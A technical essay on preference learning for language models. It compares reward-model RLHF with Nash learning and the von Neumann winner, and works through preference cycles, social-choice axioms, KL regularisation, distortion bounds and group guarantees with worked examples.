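Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the example on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The model had to name a favourite colour, and simulated raters with the rankings above supplied 2,048 comparisons. One copy of the model learned from a reward model, and another learned by self-play, using Self-Play Preference Optimization. The first came to answer red almost every time and the second blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, both answered blue, so adding a colour that nobody ranks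 first changed the reward-trained model's answer.

The experiment also used three raters whose majority preferences form a cycle. The self-play model named each colour about a third of the time, while the reward-trained model always named green. Exact scores for the three colours would have been equal, so an accident of training must have led the reward-trained model to choose green. The experiment confirms that training can reach the different targets when there are three possible answers and the rankings are noise-free. It did not measure how often the targets would differ with real raters.

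Munos and colleagues made a larger comparison, using models that summarise Reddit posts. With the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge, a self-play model's summaries beat those of a model trained against the fixed starting policy 78.9 per cent of the time. This fits the argument for an adaptive opponent, but the evidence is weak. The self-play model also beat the starting policy more often, 98.3 per cent of the time compared with 94.3 per cent for the other model. A model trained against the starting policy should be hard to outdo on this measure, unless the KL penalty held it back. The researchers used the same settings for all the game-based methods instead of tuning each one, so the gap may be due as much to training as to the targets.

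### Three nearly equal groups

In the colour example the two kinds of target choose different winners. They can also react very differently to a small change in who the raters are. Munos and colleagues imagine a population with three types of people, each of whom cares about only one comparison and answers the other two at random:

| Type | Share of population | Only firm preference |
|---|---|---|
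| 1 | 1/3 − ε | y₂ over y₁ |
| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₁ over y₃ |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₃ over y₂ |

When ε is zero, the types are equally common and the three responses form a balanced cycle. The average win rate against the other two responses is 1/2 + 3ε/8 for y₁, 1/2 − 3ε/8 for y₂, and 1/2 for y₃. So y₁ has the highest fitted score when ε is positive, and y₂ has the highest when ε is negative. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises reward always produces the response with the highest score, even if ε is only one in a million.

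The von Neumann winner gives y₁ and y₂ probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and y₃ probability 1/3 − ε. These probabilities change gradually as ε passes through zero. Munos and colleagues consider this mixture better aligned with a diverse population than a policy that always gives the same response.

A KL penalty also removes the jump in the reward-maximising target, but the change can still be steep. For small ε the fitted scores are close to ε, −ε and 0, so the target shifts noticeably once ε is comparable to β. With a uniform reference and β = 0.01, if the share of type 1 falls from 34.3 to 32.3 per cent, ε rises from −0.01 to 0.01. The probability of y₁ rises from 0.09 to 0.67 under the reward-maximising target, but only from about 0.33 to 0.34 under the regularised winner.

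The stability depends on the cycle. If there are only two responses and support for one rises from 49 to 51 per cent, the von Neumann winner jumps from one to the other just as the reward maximiser does. With a uniform reference and β = 0.01, the probability of the response gaining support rises from 0.27 to 0.73 under the regularised winner and from 0.02 to 0.98 under the reward-maximising target. The regularised winner changes less, but here that is mostly due to the scale of β.

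The probabilities in the mixture also don't follow the groups' shares in an obvious way. When type 1 raters become rarer, y₂, the response they favour, becomes more likely and y₃ becomes less likely, although these raters have no firm opinion about y₃. In a cycle, the probability of each response depends on the margin between the other two. Type 1 raters create the margin between y₁ and y₂, so their share determines how often the policy produces y₃.

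### Which pairs the raters see

So far, each pair of responses has been equally common in the data. In practice, a language model generates the responses that raters compare, and it generates some kinds far more often than others. A version of the Borda result still holds in this case. Munos and colleagues show that if both responses in each pair come from a policy π, the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's win rate against π. These scores therefore rank the responses by how well they do against the policy that supplied the data.

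In rock-paper-scissors, the reward-maximising target stays at the reference when pairs are sampled evenly. If the pairs instead come from the previous section's reference, which plays rock 80 per cent of the time and the other two 10 per cent each, most of the informative comparisons involve rock. Rock loses to paper and beats scissors, so the fitted scores put paper 1.97 above rock and scissors 1.97 below it.

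With these scores, the reward-maximising target raises paper's probability from 0.10 to 0.47 at β = 1 and plays paper almost every time at β = 0.1, even though the raters' preferences have not changed. The regularised winner is computed from the preference function, so it gives paper a probability of 0.144 at β = 1 and 0.424 at β = 0.1, regardless of which pairs the raters compared. Both targets depend on the reference through the penalty, but the reward-maximising target also depends on it through the data.

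Collecting new data keeps changing which response is favoured. Once the policy plays mostly paper, new comparisons favour scissors. If it plays paper 80 per cent of the time and rock and scissors 10 per cent each, scissors now scores 1.97 higher than paper, and a further round would favour rock. Munos and colleagues note more generally that a new round of data collection requires a new reward model, whereas developers can keep a preference model and add to its data.

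The data may also omit some pairs, as in a cycle Pásztor and colleagues discuss, where raters never compare one of the three pairs. In the three-rater cycle from the first section, each response beats the next by two to one. If the data lack the comparison between y₁ and y₃, the best fit puts y₁ log 2 above y₂ and y₂ log 2 above y₃. It then predicts that 80 per cent of raters prefer y₁ to y₃, when only a third do. The top-ranked response depends on which pair is missing.

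Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose the five raters' list of colours contains three extra copies of blue, equivalent to paraphrases of the same answer. Red's average win rate falls from 0.70 to 0.52 because it loses to each copy, while blue's falls only from 0.60 to 0.54 because it ties with its copies, so blue now scores higher. Procaccia and colleagues had language models rate answers to a single prompt and found that adding near-copies substantially changed the output of standard fitting. They propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others, which made the scores much more stable in the same test. This corrects the sampling and keeps the reward model, so sensitivity to duplicates is not by itself a reason to adopt the game.

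### How often ratings form cycles

The case for the game is strongest when majorities form cycles. *TasteRoute* (2026) measured how often this happens with generated videos, using human judgements of pools from 30 generators. In one pool, three annotators found every video acceptable, each chose a different favourite, and their majorities formed a cycle. Such cycles occurred in 7 per cent of the pools.

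Whether 7 per cent is a lot depends on how often cycles would occur by chance. Three people who rank three items at random create a cycle 5.6 per cent of the time, and larger pools give more opportunities for cycles. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five designers rank four computer-generated designs for each prompt, uses random rankings as its baseline, and these would create a cycle for 21.1 per cent of prompts. The observed rate should be lower than that if the designers share one weak order of preference and differ only through noise, and higher if they belong to factions with consistent but unrelated tastes. A cycle rate cannot distinguish these explanations without such a baseline.

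Cycles in model judges also matter, because training often uses a judge in place of people, and the judge's preferences then define the game. *TasteRoute* and *TASTE* combine the views of several people, but a single judge can produce a cycle without any disagreement between raters. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on sets of three long answers to the same question. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7 per cent of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3 per cent. A judge that chose by tossing a coin would produce cycles in at least 25 per cent of cases.

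*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a lower rate of cycles, 2 per cent, for GPT-4o on Nectar, a collection of responses from different models, when it judged on a five-point scale without written reasoning. GPT-4o produced fewer cycles than the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. In pairwise ranking, letting a judge reason in writing first made it more accurate but also produced more cycles. So the rate can depend on how the judge is asked, even with the same judge and responses.

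Cycles arise partly because some comparisons are close. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that cycles generally became more common as the compared models became closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more cycles regardless of the quality gap, apparently because it could not distinguish good answers from bad and fell back on biases, such as favouring whichever answer came first. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that earlier researchers tried six prompt templates to reduce the problem, with limited success.

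These judges are mostly older models, and the problem may shrink as models improve. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examined 20 models' choices on Quora questions and found that more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Among the 14 models without a strong position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was −0.43 and no longer statistically significant. The study measured models' own preferences, and models may not be equally consistent when they judge answers on someone else's behalf.

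Improving the judge would not remove every source of cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that one model can act like a group of people, because repeated questions may draw on different internal orderings. Each ordering is consistent, but combining them can produce a cycle. A judge that accurately represented a divided public would also reproduce the public's cycles.

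The highest reported rate of cycles comes from a test with five reward models as voters. Pásztor and colleagues trained one model each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and counted each model's preference as one vote. They compared 20 responses per prompt and found at least one cycle in 57 per cent of prompts. Complexity and verbosity counted as faults, so the models often ranked responses differently. The result shows that conflicting criteria can produce frequent cycles, but it does not measure human disagreement.

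The probability of a cycle also depends on the number of responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if at least three raters each choose a ranking uniformly at random, this probability approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The paper proves a bound of the same form for rankings drawn from the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Real raters share many opinions, for example that a garbled answer is bad, and we can't tell from either theorem how much such agreement slows this convergence for the responses a model would actually produce.

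These rates don't measure how often the targets disagree. A cycle among three poor responses makes no difference to the von Neumann winner if a fourth response beats them all. The five raters at the start of this section have no cycle, yet the reward-maximising target and the regularised winner give different colours the highest probability. To find how often such disagreements occur, researchers would need to compare the Condorcet winner with the highest-scoring response for each prompt, using enough raters to establish each majority.

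### What a single score offers

Developers may reasonably prefer a reward model even if it cannot represent every preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that human preferences often contain cycles but treats the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to them. Its pipeline looks for clusters of inconsistent labels, checks them against a model trained on verified human judgements, and corrects or down-weights labels that conflict with that model. If the cycles come from careless raters or near-ties, smoothing them out loses little of value.

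The choice depends on whether the inconsistencies are errors. Each of the three raters in the first section's cycle answers consistently, so correcting the labels until the cycle disappears would mean overruling one of them. The same pipeline can also supply cleaner data to a preference model that allows cycles, which *Skywork-Reward-V2* mentions as a possible next step.

A single score also takes less computation to use, since a reward model evaluates 20 responses in 20 steps, whereas comparing every pair takes 190. The scores can also be used after training, for instance to select the best of several drafts without choosing an opponent for them. During training the saving is less clear. Pásztor and colleagues note that most game-based methods need two responses per prompt, while PPO, a standard algorithm for maximising a reward, needs extra memory for a second learned function. Newer reward-based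 algorithms don't need that memory but sample at least as many responses as the game-based methods do. Methods that draw the opponent's responses from a mixture of policies use more resources.

Rewards can also represent how strongly people prefer one response to another. When one set of scores describes everyone, the reward-maximising target uses differences in preference strength that the game compresses, because a win rate cannot exceed 1.

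Pooled comparisons lose this information when raters differ, because the fitted scores can be the same whether each rater is unsure or the raters are firmly divided. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, even with two raters, two responses and unlimited comparisons, no method, including fitting a preference model, can always recover the raters' average reward from pooled data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to numerical ratings by least squares does give the average over raters, but this requires raters to report how much they like a response and to use the scale in the same way.

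## Guarantees for a population that disagrees

Pooled comparisons don't show how much each rater cares about a choice, so developers need other grounds for preferring one target to another. Voting theory has two approaches. The older is to list axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable way of combining opinions should meet, and check which methods meet them. The newer is to assume that each person gets some utility from each response and work out how much average utility a method can lose because it uses only comparisons.

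### What the von Neumann winner satisfies

Condorcet consistency requires a rule to choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The von Neumann winner does so with probability 1, but fitted scores can rank another response first, as they ranked red in the colour example.

Population consistency requires that if a policy is the right choice for each of two groups, it is also the right choice for the two combined. The von Neumann winner meets this requirement because a win rate in the merged population is a weighted average of the win rates in the two groups. If a policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every response in each group, it also does so in the merged population.

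Independence of clones requires that copies of a response share the probability of the original and leave the probabilities of other responses unchanged. Three extra copies of blue raised blue's fitted score above red's, but the von Neumann winner only divides blue's existing probability among blue and its copies. Composition consistency extends this to responses that aren't identical. If all the responses in a set have the same win rate against each response outside it, the rule should treat the set as one response and divide its probability as if the set's members were the only options. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) cites a theorem of Brandl and colleagues that only the von Neumann winner satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency.

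If each rater has a consistent ranking, the von Neumann winner also never produces a response z when there is another response y that every rater prefers to z. This is a form of Pareto efficiency. The response y does at least as well as z against every opponent and beats z itself, so a policy that sometimes produced z could do better by producing y instead.

### Where it fails

Suppose the three raters from the cycle in the first section compare only y₁ and y₂. Two of the three prefer y₁, so the von Neumann winner gives y₂ probability 0. Adding y₃ completes the cycle and raises y₂'s probability to 1/3, although no rater has changed their mind about y₁ and y₂.

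Adding a response can greatly change the probabilities of the others even if the policy rarely produces it. Suppose 51 per cent of raters prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. The von Neumann winner never produces y₂ when y₁ is the only alternative, but adding y₃ raises the probability of y₂ to 49 per cent, although y₃ itself has a probability of only 3 per cent.

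Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives excludes such effects. As *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) defines it, the group's preferences about a third response must not affect how the rule ranks the other two. By Arrow's theorem, with three or more alternatives, any rule that always produces a consistent ranking and satisfies both independence and Pareto efficiency must follow a single dictator. Fitted scores produce a ranking and follow no dictator, so they can't satisfy both independence and Pareto efficiency. The theorem doesn't directly cover the von Neumann winner, which is a probability distribution, but ranking responses by their probabilities still violates independence.

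Maura-Rivero and colleagues nevertheless list robustness to irrelevant alternatives among the advantages of maximal lotteries. The claim is correct if it is limited to removing responses to which the von Neumann winner gives probability 0. Removing such a response doesn't change the policy, since it still wins at least half the time against each remaining response. This covers the colour example, where blue is a Condorcet winner and green is never produced.

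Raters can also gain by lying. In the three-rater cycle, suppose rater C values y₁ at 1, y₂ at 0.9 and y₃ at 0. If C answers honestly, the result is the even mixture, which is worth 0.63 to C. If C claims to prefer y₂ to y₁, y₂ becomes the Condorcet winner and C gets 0.9.

A response can become less likely when more raters favour it over another. In the previous section's example, y₂ gained probability when a smaller share of raters favoured it over y₁.

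### What the penalty improves

All of this concerns the game without a penalty, but nearly all practical RLHF algorithms use regularisation to stay close to a reference policy. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) claims that regularisation improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, and that the Borda rule still fails key axioms when regularised.

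Whether the penalty helps with a given axiom depends on how the axiom is defined. For a single prompt, a known preference function and equally weighted raters, the equilibrium equation is enough to determine which versions can hold.

Population consistency survives intact. Suppose groups A and B have the same regularised winner π*, with the same reference and the same β. In logarithms, the equation for group A is

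log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + P_A(y ≻ π*)/β + c_A,

and the equation for B has the same form. If A makes up a share w of the merged population, the merged preference function is w·P_A + (1 − w)·P_B. Multiplying the first equation by w and the second by 1 − w and adding them gives the equilibrium equation for the merged population. That equation has only one solution, so π* is the merged population's regularised winner. This doesn't count against reward models, however. If raters see all pairs equally often, the equation for the best-fitting scores averages in the same way, so the reward-maximising target is population consistent too.

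Independence of irrelevant alternatives is harder. Take two responses and let p be the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂. Now add y₃, and let s be its probability under the new regularised winner. If the reference's odds between y₁ and y₂ stay the same, the log-odds of y₁ over y₂ change by

(s/β)·[P(y₁ ≻ y₃) − P(y₂ ≻ y₃) − (p − 1/2)].

The bracket lies between −3/2 and 3/2, so a response with a small enough s barely affects the odds between the other two. Since s is at most e^(1/β) times the reference's probability for y₃, a response that the reference never produces has no effect. The unpenalised winner lacks this protection, as the 3 per cent response showed.

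With a uniform reference, the three-rater cycle gives:

| β | Probability of y₂ without y₃ | Probability of y₂ with y₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (von Neumann winner) | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Above β = 0.24, adding y₃ lowers the probability of y₂, as one would expect. Below that value, the anomaly remains but is milder.

Arrow's independence condition fails at every β, so any proof of independence must use a different version. In the colour example at β = 1, red is slightly more likely than blue. If the two red supporters moved green from second place to last, blue would become more likely than red, even though nobody had changed their ranking of red and blue. Similar reversals are possible at any β when two responses are nearly tied, because a third response always has some probability and can change which of the two is more likely.

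The penalty is most useful for limiting manipulation. If one of n raters changes their answers, each value of the preference function changes by at most 1/n. Let π and σ be the regularised winners before and after the change, and let D be the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The uniqueness proof showed that KL(π, σ) + KL(σ, π) is zero when both policies solve the same equation. Here the equations differ slightly, and the same steps show that the sum is at most D/(βn). By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence is at least D²/2, so the sum is also at least D². Therefore D ≤ 1/(βn), and a single rater can shift at most 1/(2βn) of the total probability. With 1,000 raters and β = 0.1, that is half a percentage point.

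If utilities lie between 0 and 1, this is also the most a rater can gain by lying. A coalition of k raters can gain up to k times as much. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, give a similar bound for a wide class of regularised games. In these games, the equilibrium moves by at most the change in payoffs divided by the strength of the regulariser. The bound on a rater's gain is useless for three raters, but the penalty still helps. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, rater C's lie raises the value of the outcome from 0.63 to 0.76 instead of 0.9.

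The anomaly about support also disappears when β is large enough. Starting from the balanced cycle in that example, with a uniform reference, a small increase in support for y₂ against y₁ raises y₂'s probability if β is above 1/18 (about 0.056).

### What it weakens

Condorcet consistency doesn't survive in its strict form, since the regularised winner gives every response that the reference can produce some probability. Above the threshold in the colour example, the Condorcet winner isn't even the most likely response. An approximate version holds when β is small. If a Condorcet winner y beats every other response with probability at least 1/2 + m, the bound on win rates from the second section gives

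π*(y) ≥ 1 − (β/m)·log(1/π_ref(y)).

For blue, m is 0.1 and the reference probability is 1/3. At β = 0.01 the formula guarantees blue a probability of at least 0.89, and the actual probability is above 0.999. At β = 0.1 the formula gives no guarantee.

Regularisation weakens Pareto efficiency to a condition on probability ratios. If every rater prefers y to z, the regularised winner gives y higher odds over z than the reference policy does, but z keeps a positive probability. All five raters prefer red to green, yet green still has a probability of 0.05 at β = 0.1 and 0.27 at β = 1. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines a policy as approximately efficient if every dominated response has a probability below some small tolerance, and this definition fits the regularised winner too. The paper applies it to policies learned from limited data without a penalty, where small errors can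 also leave dominated responses with some probability.

Exact copies are still harmless if they split the original's reference probability. Language models tend to meet this condition by default, because a model that can phrase an answer in several ways spreads the answer's probability over the phrasings. Copies do matter if each one gets as much reference probability as every other response. In that case, three extra copies of blue raise its total from 0.64 to 0.85 at β = 0.1.

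Composition consistency fails even under these favourable conditions. If the policy gives a set of similar responses total probability t, it divides that probability within the set as the regularised winner would with a penalty weight of β/t instead of β. Suppose the set contains two versions of an answer that are equally likely under the reference policy, and 70 per cent of raters prefer the first. At β = 0.1, the first version receives 88 per cent of the set's probability if the policy produces only these two versions, but 73 per cent if they make up half of all responses.

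### Whether Borda's failures depend on the labels

A KL penalty can't repair the reward-maximising target in the same way, because the scores are fixed before the penalty applies. With a uniform reference, the highest-scoring response remains the most probable at every β. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* shows that the Bradley–Terry model and broad generalisations of it fail basic axioms, and proposes other rules, with strong guarantees, for learning reward functions. So the failure comes from how developers usually fit rewards and doesn't rule out every reward function.

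*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It defends a form of reward modelling that satisfies standard axioms, and argues that this form coincides with ordinary RLHF for many public datasets and for the labelling procedures behind modern models. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the relevant condition is that only one evaluator labels each comparison. RLHF then satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency, which requires the scores to reproduce the majority ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form a ranking.

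With one label per pair, that label is the majority, so a response that wins all its comparisons has the most wins and the highest score. But each majority is then only one rater's label. If a randomly chosen rater labels each pair of colours, red wins both its comparisons 40 per cent of the time and blue does so 36 per cent of the time. In the remaining 24 per cent, the labels form a cycle. The fitted scores rank the Condorcet winner first in every dataset that has one, but red still comes first more often than blue, although three of the five raters prefer blue to red. Pooling the labels from many such datasets restores the Borda order.

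### Distortion

Unlike axioms, distortion takes into account how well off people are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response. A policy's average utility is the mean over people and over the policy's responses. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average.

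In classical voting theory, distortion grows with the number of alternatives, because a ranking doesn't reveal whether a preference is strong or slight. Gölz and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people are noisy. A person whose utilities for y and y' are u and v picks y with probability

f(b(u − v)), where f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is a separate Bradley–Terry model for each person, with a shared parameter b that measures how sharply choices respond to utility. People answer almost at random when they barely care, and more consistently the more they care, so the pooled win rates contain some information about strength of preference.

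Win rates would identify the best response exactly if f were a straight line, since averaging over people would then give differences in average utility. The loss comes from its curvature. Let h = f(b) − 1/2, which is how far a person's choice between their most and least valued responses can move from an even chance. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

f(b(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (b/4)·u − h·v.

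When u exceeds v, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope b/4. When v exceeds u, the curve lies below the line from the origin to its endpoint, which has slope h. Since h is at most b/4, the inequality holds in both cases.

The rest of the proof is short. In the version of the game that Gölz and colleagues analyse, both players must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference. The equilibrium policy π then wins at least half of its comparisons with every policy inside the limit, including the one with the highest average utility, π°. Averaging the inequality over people and responses gives

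0 ≤ P(π ≻ π°) − 1/2 ≤ (b/4)·U(π) − h·U(π°),

where U is average utility. The ratio U(π°)/U(π) is therefore at most b/(4h), which equals

(b/2)·(1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)).

For large b this is close to b/2. The paper gives it as (1/2 + o(1))·b, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as b grows. The next table compares it with the upper bound for reward-based learning without a KL constraint, which is the square of the same expression.

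| b | How often a person picks their best response over their worst | Distortion bound, Nash learning | Upper bound, reward-based learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

### A KL limit and a KL penalty

The main theorem of Gölz and colleagues applies to a limit on KL divergence, whereas the regularised winner is defined with a KL penalty. A corollary extends the result to a penalty of any weight. Its proof relies only on the fact that the regularised winner beats or ties every policy no further from the reference than it is, which follows from the bound in the second section. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that the guarantee holds for any reference policy and any strength of regularisation.

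However, the benchmark depends on the policy being judged. The regularised winner reaches at least a fraction 4h/b of the best average utility among policies no further from the reference than itself. When β is large, that set contains little besides policies close to the reference, so the guarantee is easy to meet. Gölz and colleagues point out that a method that always returned the reference would have a perfect distortion of 1 by this standard, so they define distortion with a fixed limit on distance from the reference.

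The same bound also covers policies that stray further. If π' has a divergence from the reference that is larger by Δ, then

U(π*) ≥ (4h/b)·U(π') − (4β/b)·Δ.

With b = 4.6 and β = 0.1, the last term lowers the bound by 0.087 for each unit of extra divergence Δ. The reduction is modest for a policy that merely favours polite texts, but for a policy that always produces one particular long text, Δ can be in the dozens, which makes the bound vacuous.

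### Why no method does better on the same data

Gölz and colleagues also show that no method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per person, however many people take part. Suppose b = 4.6. About 2.3 per cent of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 97.7 per cent value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.01. When the special response is compared with another, the minority almost always picks it and the majority picks it slightly less than half the time. The two effects cancel, so every comparison between two responses splits evenly.

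The data don't show which response is special, and with many responses a guess is almost certain to be wrong. The special response has 2.34 times the average utility of each of the others (0.023 against 0.0098). If each person makes several comparisons, the pattern of one person's answers could reveal the special response. Even then, the limit applies to any method that rarely chooses a Condorcet loser (a response that loses to every other), including Nash learning and reward-based learning.

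The ratio makes this example look worse than it is, since the loss is only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger losses come with smaller ratios. If the majority values its responses at 0.5 and the minority makes up 45 per cent of people, the comparisons are again all even. The special response is worth 0.45 on average and the others 0.27, which is a loss of 0.18 and a ratio of 1.67.

Reward-based learning does worse than this limit. For three or more responses, its distortion is strictly higher than that of Nash learning even without a KL constraint, and for large b it is at least (1 − o(1))·b, about twice that of Nash learning. Its true distortion lies somewhere between b and b²/4. DPO has the same distortion because it reaches the same policy with unlimited data.

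### How a reference can make a reward model fail badly

With a KL limit, the distortion of reward-based learning can grow exponentially in b. The construction of Gölz and colleagues uses three responses, and it works with b = 4.6 and these utilities:

| Share of people | Utility of y₁ | Utility of y₂ | Utility of y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the reference never produces y₃, which almost everyone likes best, and gives y₁ and y₂ probability 1/2 each. The policy can then only choose between y₁ and y₂. The average utility of y₁ is 0.21 and that of y₂ is 0.05, and 70 per cent of people would pick y₁ over y₂.

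Suppose also that the comparison data come from another source, in which y₃ appears 100 times as often as either y₁ or y₂. The reward model's scores for y₁ and y₂ then depend almost entirely on their comparisons with y₃. Both usually lose, but y₂ wins 5.9 per cent of the time, because a minority strongly prefers it, while y₁ wins only 5.1 per cent. The best-fitting score for y₂ is therefore 0.08 higher than the score for y₁. At β = 0.01, the reward-maximising target gives y₂ a probability above 99.9 per cent, for an average utility of 0.05. The regularised winner uses the direct comparison between y₁ and y₂ and almost always produces y₁.

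The ratio here is about 4, still below the upper bound of 5.5 for reward-based learning without a constraint. At b = 10, with the majority's value for y₁ lowered to 0.1, a minority of two people in 10,000 is enough to put y₂ first, and the ratio is 500. The data must also be more lopsided, with y₃ at least 21,000 times as common as the others. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion has no upper bound at any b.

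These exponential and unbounded results depend on a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference. Developers often have raters compare samples from the reference model itself. For this case, Gölz and colleagues know only the lower bound of about b and leave the exact distortion as an open problem. The results are a good reason to worry about preference data collected from other models, but they don't show that ordinary RLHF loses utility exponentially.

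### Strong preferences against many mild ones

A common objection to the game is that a win rate can't exceed 1, so a person who cares enormously counts for hardly more than one who is merely sure of their preference. Vojnović gives an example with three models that learn from one another. The central model has a quarter of the influence and rewards of 6, 0 and 0.3 for y₁, y₂ and y₃. The other two share the remaining three quarters, and each has rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5.

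If the models are compared with a fixed opponent while staying close to one another, their rewards add up. The central model contributes 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 in favour of y₁ and the others contribute 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 in favour of y₂, so y₁ wins. If the opponent also comes from the group, only the preference probabilities count, measured from 0.5. The central model almost certainly prefers y₁, which contributes at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The others prefer y₂ with probability 0.73, which contributes 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17, so y₂ wins. Neither arrangement exactly matches the regularised winner's game. In the closest version, where each model keeps its own fixed reference, the three models end up with different policies and no common choice between y₁ and y₂.

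The example also applies to a single policy if we treat the influences as shares of a population. Then 55 per cent of raters prefer y₂ to y₁ and 57 per cent prefer it to y₃, so y₂ is the Condorcet winner, although its average reward is half that of y₁.

One reply is that the distortion bound already includes this loss. Dividing the rewards by 6 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1 with b = 6, and the average utilities become 0.25 for y₁, 0.125 for y₂ and 0.075 for y₃. The von Neumann winner therefore has a ratio of 2, within the bound of 3.01. An ordinary reward model would do no better. If it were fitted to evenly sampled comparisons, it would give y₂ the highest score, because y₂ has the highest average win rate. The rule that chose y₁ used each model's rewards separately, and pooling the comparisons removes that information before either method is applied.

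The reply is correct, but the bound grows with the strength of the preferences it is supposed to protect. If the central model's reward for y₁ were 60 instead of 6, the comparisons would hardly change, but the ratio would be 20 and the bound would be 30. The guarantee would then be only one thirtieth of the best average, which is of little use.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that training makes people better off. In this example, a uniform reference has an average utility of 0.150. The von Neumann winner beats it in 54 per cent of comparisons but lowers the average utility to 0.125. At β = 0.1, the regularised winner has an average utility of 0.151, almost the same as the reference.

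Treating consistency as a sign of strong preferences has another problem. Because b is assumed to be the same for everyone, a careful rater with mild preferences looks like a careless one with strong preferences. The axioms don't require this assumption, but they imply nothing about utility.

### Guarantees for groups

A policy can also maximise average utility while giving one group nothing. Suppose 60 per cent of people value only y₁ and 40 per cent value only y₂. The von Neumann winner always produces y₁, which maximises average utility, so the distortion is 1. For the 40 per cent alone, the distortion is infinite because their average utility is zero.

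A service that knows something about its users could give different people different policies. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) covers this case for groups that the developer names in advance, such as users with certain settings. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can solve a separate game for each. If the groups overlap, one person may belong to several but can receive only one distribution over responses. Solving a separate game for every combination of memberships would split the data among up to 2^K cases for K groups.

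Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps a distribution for each group. For each new user, it combines the distributions of that user's groups, observes one comparison and updates those distributions. The resulting policy depends on a person's group memberships, and on average over each group, no fixed policy within the KL limit beats it by more than a small error. The argument with the inequality above then applies to each group separately, so with enough comparisons, each group's distortion relative to its best fixed policy is at most the same b/(4h). The worst case can't be improved, because group membership may carry no information about what people want.

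Groups that share tastes get a much better guarantee. Let R be the average utility members would get from their personal favourites minus the average they would get from the best fixed policy for the group. Brodkey and colleagues show that, apart from sampling error, the group loses at most (b/(4h) − 1)·R compared with that fixed policy. The proof applies the same inequality to each person's shortfall from their favourite. With b = 4.6 and R = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.067. If the best fixed policy gives members an average of 0.8, this bound guarantees them at least 0.73, whereas the general bound guarantees only 0.34.

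The theorem also applies to a whole population treated as one group, so without a KL constraint it covers the ordinary von Neumann winner. The large distortions above therefore occur only when people want different things, and a population that mostly agrees avoids them even when b is high.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per respondent for training and used held-out ratings to measure utility. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are far from the theoretical worst case, as one might expect with only four options and real preferences. Because the comparisons were simulated, the experiment tests how the methods combine opinions but not whether people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

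## Nash-MD: mirror descent towards the regularised winner

The guarantees for the regularised winner are useful only if training can get close to it. Repeated best responses can oscillate without converging. Munos and colleagues proposed the Nash-MD algorithm along with this target, and it damps these oscillations.

### Why averaging is impractical

Game theorists have long known procedures whose average strategy approaches the equilibrium of a constant-sum game. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to an even mixture of the opponent's past strategies. In rock-paper-scissors without a penalty, the current policy is nearly always a single response, which another response beats. Only the average policy over many rounds approaches the equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors.

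Regret minimisation has the same limitation. A player's regret is the gap between the payoff of the best fixed policy in hindsight and the payoff the player received. If both players' average regret falls towards zero, their average policies approach an equilibrium, but their current policies may keep circling it.

For a language model, sampling from the average of many policies means picking one of the past models at random and using it to generate the whole response, so the developer would have to keep all of them. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand past versions would need 14 terabytes. Fictitious play also needs responses from these old models during training, because it compares new responses with theirs.

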